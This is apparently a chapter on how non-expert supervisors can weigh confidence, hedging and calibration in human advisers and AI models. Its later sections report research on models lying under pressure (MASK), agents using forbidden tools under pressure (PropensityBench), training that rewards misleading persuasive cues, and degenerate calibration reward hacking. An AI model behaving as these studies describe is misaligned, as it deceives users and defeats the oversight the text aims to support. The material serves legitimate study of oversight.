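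| Less accurate handovers given the top mark | Likelihood ratio of the top mark | Chance of accuracy after the top mark | Chance of accuracy after a lower mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, as observed | 4.2 | 94% | 57% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 90% | 62% |
| 45% | 1.6 | 85% | 67% |
| 70% | 1.0 | 79% | 79% |

In the last row, the top mark is equally common with accurate and less accurate handovers, so supervisors are back at the base rate. They might not notice, because they would give the top mark to about 80 of the 114 handovers instead of 67. The handovers would seem to have improved even though no more of them were accurate. Wen's evaluators approved more answers for much the same reason.

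Even partial imitation makes a cue less reliable. In Wen's experiment, approval of wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. An equal rise from 17% would reduce the chance that a fully trusted handover is accurate from 94% to about 87% or 88%. This would roughly double the share of trusted handovers that are less accurate, from 6% to 12% or 13%. The loss is larger when accurate handovers are rarer. If only half of all handovers were accurate, the top mark would raise the chance of accuracy to 81% with a ratio of 4.2, but only to 61% with a ratio of 1.6.

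### When a trained cue is still true

A cue can remain useful after training if developers reward accuracy itself. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the same kinds of model again, this time rewarding the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing the full set of tests. Both became more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. Evaluators of the programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' quality more closely.

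In the reading task, however, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did nothing to improve the explanations. Rewarding correct answers can make a model's answers more trustworthy, but it does not guarantee sound explanations.

Spence's condition helps to explain when a persuasive cue will stay with good answers. Suppose that adding the cue to a wrong answer raises the model's score by g if the rater misses the mistake, but lowers it by l if the rater catches it. If raters catch a share p of the mistakes, training encourages the cue on wrong answers whenever

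(1 − p) × g > p × l

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, for example, raters have to catch more than a quarter of the mistakes before the cue lowers the expected reward for a wrong answer. If they catch less than a quarter, training makes the cue more common on wrong answers. Developers can raise the penalty, but no penalty helps if raters never catch the mistakes.

The model must also be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Otherwise, training can only make the cue more or less common on right and wrong answers alike, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Training a model to state how likely it is to be right depends on the same ability. The model's tasks must also resemble those it was trained on, because a cue that accompanied correct answers in school mathematics may not do so in tax law.

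An automatic check does not guarantee that training rewards accuracy. In Wen's programming task, training with two simple automatic tests led to misleading programs, but training with the full set of tests did not. A supervisor buying an AI system can ask the developer what earned a reward in training. For a diagnostic system, "diagnoses that a later biopsy confirmed" is a much better answer than "reports that doctors approved."

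Some answers have results that take months to appear, and raters usually judge them long before then. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight to reduce the problems of training on ratings. In principle, a rater who sees how a recommendation turned out needs to rely less on how it sounded. But a simulation can only expose mistakes whose consequences it predicts correctly.

### What a conversation can establish

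Managers can also check people's understanding by talking to them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that this part of human delegation does not carry over to AI agents. They start from the management writer Peter Drucker's advice that managers set goals and limits in advance, leave subordinates to do the work, and assess the results afterwards. This assumes that subordinates have learned what matters through professional training and from colleagues. The manager can ask whether they see why a task is important, and correct any misunderstanding.

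An AI agent has had no such professional upbringing and has not picked up an organisation's unwritten rules. A conversation with it may not change how it behaves later. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. It has to know, for instance, which work is confidential and which requests it may decline. They recommend that supervisors write down the values and limits that a human assistant would absorb over time, and specify when the agent must stop and ask. Supervisors should then inspect what it did and revise the instructions.

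Testing how hard a cue is to fake supports this argument. Ouchi's hospitals relied on long professional schooling as evidence that doctors and nurses shared the hospitals' aims, and few people would spend years in school just to appear committed. When someone with that schooling says they understand why confidentiality matters, the schooling is some evidence that they mean it. A language model can produce the same sentence in a second, whether or not it will keep information confidential.

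The contrast has limits. Language models learn from a large amount of professional writing, including codes of ethics, and developers train them further to follow rules. An agent with memory can also store a correction and apply it next time. Baum and colleagues claim only that supervisors cannot rely on these channels as they would with a person.

Supervisors can get better evidence by changing the reason for an instruction and watching what the agent does. Baum and colleagues count a system as responding to a reason only if its behaviour would change if the reason changed. The group leader could tell the agent that a confidential paper has appeared in a journal and see whether it starts to answer questions about that paper while still protecting the others. An agent that had only learned to talk about confidentiality would probably get some of these cases wrong. The check is weaker if the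 agent can tell it is being tested, so the group leader should use ordinary messages and look at the replies afterwards.

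## Weighing admitted uncertainty

Human advisers who admit doubt may lose clients or a supervisor's respect, so they have a reason to hide it. A language model can add "I'm not sure" to any answer with almost no penalty. In both cases, the admission helps a supervisor only if it comes more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Most listeners cannot tell whether it does, and judge the answer by how sure the adviser sounds.

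### Why confidence passes for competence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched the results reasonably well, while the other's were too extreme. According to Wake Forest University's early announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the two advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students still preferred to hire the overconfident one.

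The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the last of the three experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct predictions the students believed each had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The shortcut has some basis, because people who know more are often more confident. But the link can be weak or absent, and an adviser who knows about the shortcut can exploit it.

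Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, ran experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports. People who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. However, Price and Stone's last experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard liked the overconfident adviser more, so a thoughtful supervisor may still be swayed by overconfidence.

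### When errors come to light

Confidence can backfire once listeners see a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes the study in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a transcript, in which the main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also wrongly placed a thief's departure an hour and a half too early.

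Students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one when they read a version without the mistake, and less credible when they read about the mistake. An unsure prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who had made none. In a second experiment, with 103 participants, two witnesses contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants believed the more confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they believed the less confident one.

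MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether the two match. A supervisor who lacks the skill to recognise mistakes may never get that evidence.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when the evidence is missing or costs money. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen full-body photographs. Participants were therefore in a similar position to a supervisor who knows less than the person they oversee, although the adviser had better information rather than more ability. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. At each confidence level, half of the advisers were right about all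 five photographs and half were wrong about all five.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Confident advisers were rated slightly higher than unconfident ones when they were accurate (4.0 against 3.7 on a five-point scale), but lower when they were inaccurate (2.2 against 2.8). The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how far they moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it fully.

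| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. When participants had no information about the advisers' accuracy, they followed inaccurate advisers as much as accurate ones, and confident advisers much more than unsure ones.

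When the information was for sale, it cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and participants could earn at most two. An adviser's confidence discouraged people from checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought the information, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they followed the advice, but people who chose to buy the information may have been more careful to begin with.

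A supervisor who checks only the answers that come with doubts will make the same mistake, and will never catch a subordinate who hides doubts. Real supervisors also have a harder task than these participants, because a subordinate who is wrong once in every five answers is much harder to identify than one who is wrong five times in a row.

### Asking for doubts in a form that results can contradict

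Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that advisers lose respect for some admissions of doubt but not others. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people either made a forecast after receiving advice and rated the advice, or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability, or the opinion that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

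These results suggest that asking for a specific estimate is better than asking "Are you sure?" For example, a supervisor can ask a builder for the chance that a job will finish by June, or for the earliest and latest likely dates. The builder loses little by answering, and the supervisor gets an estimate to compare with what happens, whereas "I'm not sure" fits any outcome.

The supervisor should write down the adviser's answer before telling the adviser anything. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how police officers used to present line-ups that contained only suspects. When a witness hesitantly picked one, an officer might say that it was clearly the right choice, and the witness would express more confidence the next time. The jury then heard only the later, more confident statement. A supervisor who nods at a tentative answer and asks again may likewise lead the adviser to express more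 confidence.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An adviser is well calibrated if claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the example of a weather forecaster in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

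Greater skill does not guarantee better calibration. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts predict more accurately than novices but also claim more precision, so the two groups are often similarly overconfident.

The Brier score measures how good a set of stated probabilities is. If an adviser states the probability q of being right, the score for that answer is

(q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An adviser who is 80% sure scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, and the average over many answers is the adviser's Brier score.

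Advisers cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or by false modesty. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on what the adviser states, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Two advisers with the same accuracy

Imagine two tax advisers, Ruth and Omar, who each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ruth says she is about 70% sure of every answer. Omar is 90% sure of 60 answers, and 54 of those are right. He is 40% sure of the other 40, and 16 of those are right.

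Ruth and Omar are both perfectly calibrated, but Ruth's hedge is useless for telling her right answers from her wrong ones. She attaches it to every answer, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Omar says 90% on 54 of his 70 right answers (77%) and 6 of his 30 wrong ones (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 and raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 90%. Their Brier scores, 0.21 for Ruth and 0.15 for Omar, reflect this difference.

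If their manager can pay for 40 second opinions on Omar's answers, they are best spent on the 40 he doubts, which contain 24 of his 30 mistakes. With Ruth, the manager has to choose 40 answers at random and will catch about 12 mistakes. Omar's doubts are therefore more useful to the manager, though Ruth may seem humbler because she never claims to be more than 70% sure.

Suppose Ruth says 95% every time instead. Her Brier score worsens to 0.27, but a manager who knows her record can read her 95% as 70%. Supervisors can correct for steady overconfidence in this way, but if the stated confidence never varies, they cannot use it to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

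An adviser's admitted uncertainty is informative when it rises and falls with their chance of being wrong, and a supervisor can confirm this only by comparing it with results. Palmeira and Heath found that people already treat varying confidence as a sign of expertise, and that advisers can seem more expert by being less sure on average but varying their confidence more. An adviser could imitate this by varying their stated confidence at random. The Dutch GPs who valued trainees for knowing their limits could check afterwards whether a request for help had been justified, but a less skilled supervisor needs someone else's answers to compare against.

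### What models know and what users think they know

Users of a language model normally see only its text, but researchers can often also read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers with their usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so the model was usually more skilled than they were on those questions.

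Participants generally overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey to users.

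In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence stated in the models' explanations ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanations, from a bare statement of confidence to a long argument. Participants adjusted their estimates to the stated confidence. But they also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor should therefore not take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

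The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with the usual explanations and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, but it suggests that accurate hedging helps even people who know little about the subject.

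However, better information about the model's doubts did not help participants find the right answer. When they replaced the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. Less skilled supervisors can use an honest hedge to decide when to get help, but they still need access to someone who can provide it.

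### Hedges that models add unprompted

Models' wording does not usually reflect their uncertainty unless someone sets them up to do this. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. They also asked each question with a necessary detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters noted whether each answer contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might".

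The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore some evidence that an answer was wrong, with a likelihood ratio (right to wrong) of 11.1/24.7, or 0.45. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so the absence of one was very weak evidence that an answer was right. The ratio for an unhedged answer is 88.9/75.3, or about 1.2, which raises the chance that it is right from 56% to 60%.

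A good assistant would ask for a missing detail. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of the cases where a detail was missing, and guessed in the rest. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but there was no clear increase in how often they hedged their wrong answers. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and used the lowest reasoning settings, which may have left less room for doubts. They also did not test the proprietary models that many organisations use. But Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models were also overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is unfortunate for supervisors, who depend most on a model's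 own assessment when a task is too hard for them to judge.

### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks count only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show why this encourages models to guess. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, and its wrong guesses will score the same as "I don't know".

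OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced an earlier version of this work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others:

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Share of the answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

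A ranking that counts only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. A supervisor who cannot spot a wrong answer would be much better off with the other model.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. If a mistake costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when

p > L/(1 + L)

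With a penalty of 3, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The researchers tried this on four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce mistakes, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at right answers would reject the change. When the researchers stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers and scored the models accordingly, the method improved the results of all four.

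Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They gave fewer answers as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. Supervisors can reduce guessing by telling a model the penalty for a mistake, but this probably won't eliminate the guessing.

Training on ratings may also discourage models from admitting doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Price and Stone's students showed a similar preference when judging financial advisers. Kalai and colleagues' earlier paper shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and notes that this training can make models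 less well calibrated.

### How often leading models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. It calls this the hallucination rate.

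| Model and setting | Date reported | Guessed when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Late October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Late October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late October 2026 | 4% |

The GPT figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

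These rates greatly affect how far a supervisor can trust a model's answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The one that guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 30 wrong answers, so about 63% of its answers are right. The one that guesses on 4% gives 2 wrong answers, so 96% are right. The rates do not measure how much a model knows, since a useless model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

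The rate can depend on the setting as well as the model, so a rate measured on factual questions may not hold for other work, such as legal drafting. Supervisors should therefore use the published figures to help choose a model for a trial, then measure the rate again on their own tasks.

### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can also reward a model directly for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the method. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence, q, and receives

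reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it is probably wrong.

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected reward of p². This reward grows with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers. It cannot raise its reward by deliberately giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad.

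The logarithmic score, another well-known proper scoring rule, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. It penalises confident mistakes without limit, so a model that is often wrong may do best by avoiding risk altogether. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and says so, its expected reward with the logarithmic penalty is about −0.31. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

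Damani and colleagues observed this in a simple test task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect even though its accuracy was 0%. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. A supplier who advertises a well-calibrated system should therefore also state how often it is right.

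This training requires someone to know the right answers, which is easier in mathematics than in management consulting. A supervisor can use the same score to check whether stated confidence still matches accuracy on other tasks.

### A procedure for supervisors who lack the skill

Suppose the owner of a small building firm uses an AI system to answer questions about building regulations but cannot judge the answers. The owner can pay a qualified inspector to answer 100 questions from past projects, then mix those questions into the system's ordinary work. They should look like any other question, so that the system cannot detect the test, and come from the firm's own files, because the system may have learned published questions and their answers during training.

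In each request, the owner should ask for the probability that the answer is right, allow "I don't know", and state the consequences of a mistake. The owner should not give an opinion first. In a few extra questions, the owner can leave out a necessary detail, such as the height of the building, and count how often the system asks for it.

The owner then groups the answers by stated confidence and compares them with the inspector's. The results might look like this invented example:

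| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 55% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All answers | 100 | 74 | 74% |

The system is overconfident at every level, but its confidence still separates better answers from worse ones. The owner can treat a stated 95% as roughly 88%, and a stated 55% as a little under half. The system's Brier score is 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.19 for an adviser with the same accuracy who said 74% every time. If the shares in the last column had all been close to 74%, the stated confidence would not have helped the owner tell better answers from worse ones, however modest it sounded. The groups are small, so the shares are rough estimates.

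The owner can now send the 20 least confident answers in every 100 to the inspector, and perhaps the 30 in the middle group when a mistake would be expensive. The owner should also send a random sample of the most confident answers, because that group contains 6 of the 26 mistakes, and Sah and colleagues' study shows how easily people stop checking a confident adviser.

Asking an AI system the same question twice, in separate conversations, takes almost no effort and no knowledge of the regulations. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and gave three different answers, all of them wrong. Contradictory answers are a clear warning, but a system can also repeat the same mistake, so the inspector is still needed when the answers match.

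The procedure also works for human staff if they know that some questions have known answers but not which ones, and they may improve as a result. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that most people rarely get such feedback. Police officers, for example, become more confident with experience that they can detect lies, but seldom find out promptly and clearly whether they were right.

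The results apply only to work similar to what was tested. If all of the inspector's questions were about house extensions, the owner has no evidence about the system's confidence on a question about a hospital. The difference between types of question can be large. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the models got 57% of specialist questions wrong but only 34% of general ones. A supervisor can often notice that the work has changed without understanding the answers, for instance when the questions involve a new type of building, another country's rules or new regulations. A sudden rise or fall in the share of answers with 95% confidence is another reason to look more closely. So is a new version of the system, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement. In each case, the inspector should review the answers again, including the confident ones, until the owner has enough known results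 for a new table.

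## Weighing behaviour under stress

Supervisors often decide whom to trust by watching how people cope when work goes wrong. They assume that keeping up a good appearance takes attention, so someone dealing with an emergency has less attention to spare and falls back on habit. If so, supervisors should learn more from behaviour under stress than from behaviour on a quiet day. The idea appeals to supervisors who lack the skill they oversee, because they can see whether a surgeon stays calm without understanding the operation. However, the evidence is much stronger for judging people by what they do under stress than by how calm they look.

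### Asking people how they cope

Asking people how well they work when tired may mislead a supervisor, because many give implausibly good accounts of themselves. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) surveyed 1,033 doctors and nurses from operating theatres and intensive care units in five countries, and compared their attitudes with those of more than 30,000 airline crew members. Among consultant surgeons, 70% denied that fatigue affected their performance, compared with 47% of consultant anaesthetists and 26% of pilots.

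The survey did not measure how well anyone worked when tired, so it cannot show which surgeons misjudged themselves. Pilots may also have learned in training which answers were expected. But people who believe that fatigue does not affect them have little reason to hand over a task or ask a colleague to check it. A third of the intensive care staff did not acknowledge that they made errors, and more than half found mistakes hard to discuss. A manager will therefore learn less from asking a surgeon "Are you all right to go on?" than from checking how many hours the surgeon has been on duty.

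### Reading people's demeanour

Most people are poor at judging honesty from the way someone speaks and looks. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

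The judges therefore believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, so an honest manner has a likelihood ratio of 61/53, or 1.15. A supervisor learns almost nothing from a subordinate's manner at that ratio. If 80% of the subordinate's statements are true, an honest manner raises the probability that a particular statement is true to 82%, and a dishonest manner lowers it to 77%.

Pressure can make demeanour even more misleading. Bond and DePaulo found that people appear more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest subordinate whose job depends on being believed may look like a liar. Observers also tend to mistake a lack of skill for dishonesty. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent people seemed and how deceptive others judged them to be. Supervisors could easily disbelieve a nervous beginner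 who reports a problem truthfully.

The same meta-analysis concluded that lies are hard to detect mainly because liars and honest people behave too much alike. Observers rarely rely on the wrong signs. Police officers and judges detect lies no better than students do, and confident observers are no more accurate than hesitant ones. Supervisors are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by learning to read faces.

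### What simulators can show

A simulator lets a supervisor put everyone through the same emergency and record what they do. To show that the results predict performance at work, researchers have to follow the same people from the simulator to their jobs. Two studies summarised in *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* examined closely related questions, but neither established whether simulator results predict performance at work.

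The first study observed 27 Norwegian trauma teams in simulated emergencies. Teams whose members provided more information managed the patient better, with a correlation of 0.51, or about a quarter of the variation in management scores. Teams that coordinated poorly managed the patient worse. But teams whose members supported each other more carried out fewer of the key medical actions, and 21 other correlations between teamwork and patient care were not statistically significant. With 26 correlations tested, one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

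The other study observed 31 heart operations at one American hospital. Surgeons made more errors when teamwork problems disrupted the operation more often, and a statistical model with five predictors explained about 55% of the variation in errors. The researchers did not compare performance in these real operations with anyone's results in a simulator. Together, the two studies give some support to watching how team members share information, but they do not show that a surgeon who does well in a simulator will do well in the operating theatre.

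Passing a simulated emergency also shows only that someone could handle that emergency. The captain in the Detroit collision, for instance, had passed his retraining before he got lost in the fog. A supervisor who uses a simulator can ask experts which situations have caused trouble and whether the test includes them.

### Composure and conduct

Composure is how calm a person appears, for example in a steady voice or an unhurried report. Conduct is what the person does, such as finishing the checklist, reporting a mistake or asking for help. A surgeon whose hands shake may still insist on the final count of instruments, which a calm surgeon may skip.

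Conduct is usually harder to imitate than a calm voice, which people can practise and use whether or not their work is sound. Someone who stops to report an error risks blame and loses time when it is shortest. By Spence's reasoning, a cue is better evidence when it is harder for careless people to produce than for careful ones. Conduct can still be partly a performance, as with the residents who chose their questions to impress their supervisors.

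A written procedure, like the airlines' landing limits, lets supervisors check some kinds of conduct without needing much skill themselves. A hospital manager can compare how often a team completed its checklist on the busiest days and on quiet ones, using records staff made before anyone planned to look at them. The busiest days may bring harder cases, so the fairest comparison is between operations of the same kind.

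### What stress can mean for a language model

A language model is under pressure when something in its situation makes following the rules harder or less rewarding, whether or not the model feels anything. The pressure may be a deadline, a hostile user, a threat to replace the model, a tool that keeps failing or a very long task. A supervisor can observe all of these from outside and vary them in a test.

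*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) distinguishes pressure that someone writes into a request from pressure that builds up as an agent works. An agent may begin with several permitted ways to finish a task and lose them one by one as its budget runs out or its tools break. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang gave agents travel-planning tasks of more than 50 steps, or added occasional tool errors and incomplete results. Agents met the requirements less often under either change, and compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

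The agents may have broken the requirements without choosing to. On a long task, an agent may lose track of an instruction or make more mistakes. To tell misconduct from inability, researchers need to establish what a model can do, or what it says it believes, when it is not under pressure.

### When a model contradicts itself

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for honesty. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each model answered a neutral question about the fact three times. If the fact was simply true or false, the model also answered indirect questions about it. It also received a request that gave it a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had consistently said without pressure.

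The benchmark therefore separates lies from mistakes. If a model always gives the same wrong poverty rate, it is inaccurate but not lying. Scale Labs, which ranks models on this benchmark, says about a fifth of the examples concern widely documented facts.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed scores for ten, which lied in anywhere from 26.6% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). No model in their comparison gave an openly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, because models often avoided the question. In a separate analysis of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

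These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. An AI judge classified the answers, and its final results agreed with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 test cases. Some examples involve lying to the user, while others involve writing material that could deceive somebody else, which a model might do because it follows instructions too readily.

The method suits supervisors who are much less skilled than those they oversee, because they do not need to know the right answer. Suppose an AI system tells a manager in a neutral conversation that a building needs a second fire exit, but leaves this out when warned that the client will cancel if costs rise. The manager can ask an engineer about the inconsistency without knowing any building regulations. However, this check misses a system that is consistently wrong, as does asking the same question twice.

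### Pressure or repeated failure

*The MASK Benchmark* examined what models say, while *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) examined what models do when they have tools. In 979 simulated scenarios, an agent had to complete a task with either a safe tool or a forbidden one. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the error was not its fault.

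The agent first worked without added pressure. It then received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages, and had up to 12 turns to act after each. Depending on the run, the messages concerned time, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, an offer of more power, or weaker oversight. The first came from automated systems and the last from top executives or board members. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or had received all the messages.

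On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. When asked, they said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use it. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average under pressure to 64.2%, even though the warning about its consequences remained.

The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% does not measure pressure alone, because pressured agents also had more time to misbehave and saw the safe tool fail more often. The unpressured figure covers one stage of the run, while the pressured figure covers all 13. Suppose an agent had the same small chance of using the forbidden tool at every stage, and the messages made no difference. If that chance is c, the probability that the agent uses the tool at least once in 13 stages is

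1 − (1 − c)^13

The last column of the table gives this probability for five of the models:

| Model | Used the forbidden tool without pressure | Used it at any stage with pressure | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Over 99% |

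The extra stages alone could explain GPT-4o's result, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The calculation is rough and probably overstates their effect, since some scenarios tempt a model much more than others. The messages also seem to have mattered, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after one. But the agent's situation changed in several ways at once, and the headline figures do not show how much each change mattered.

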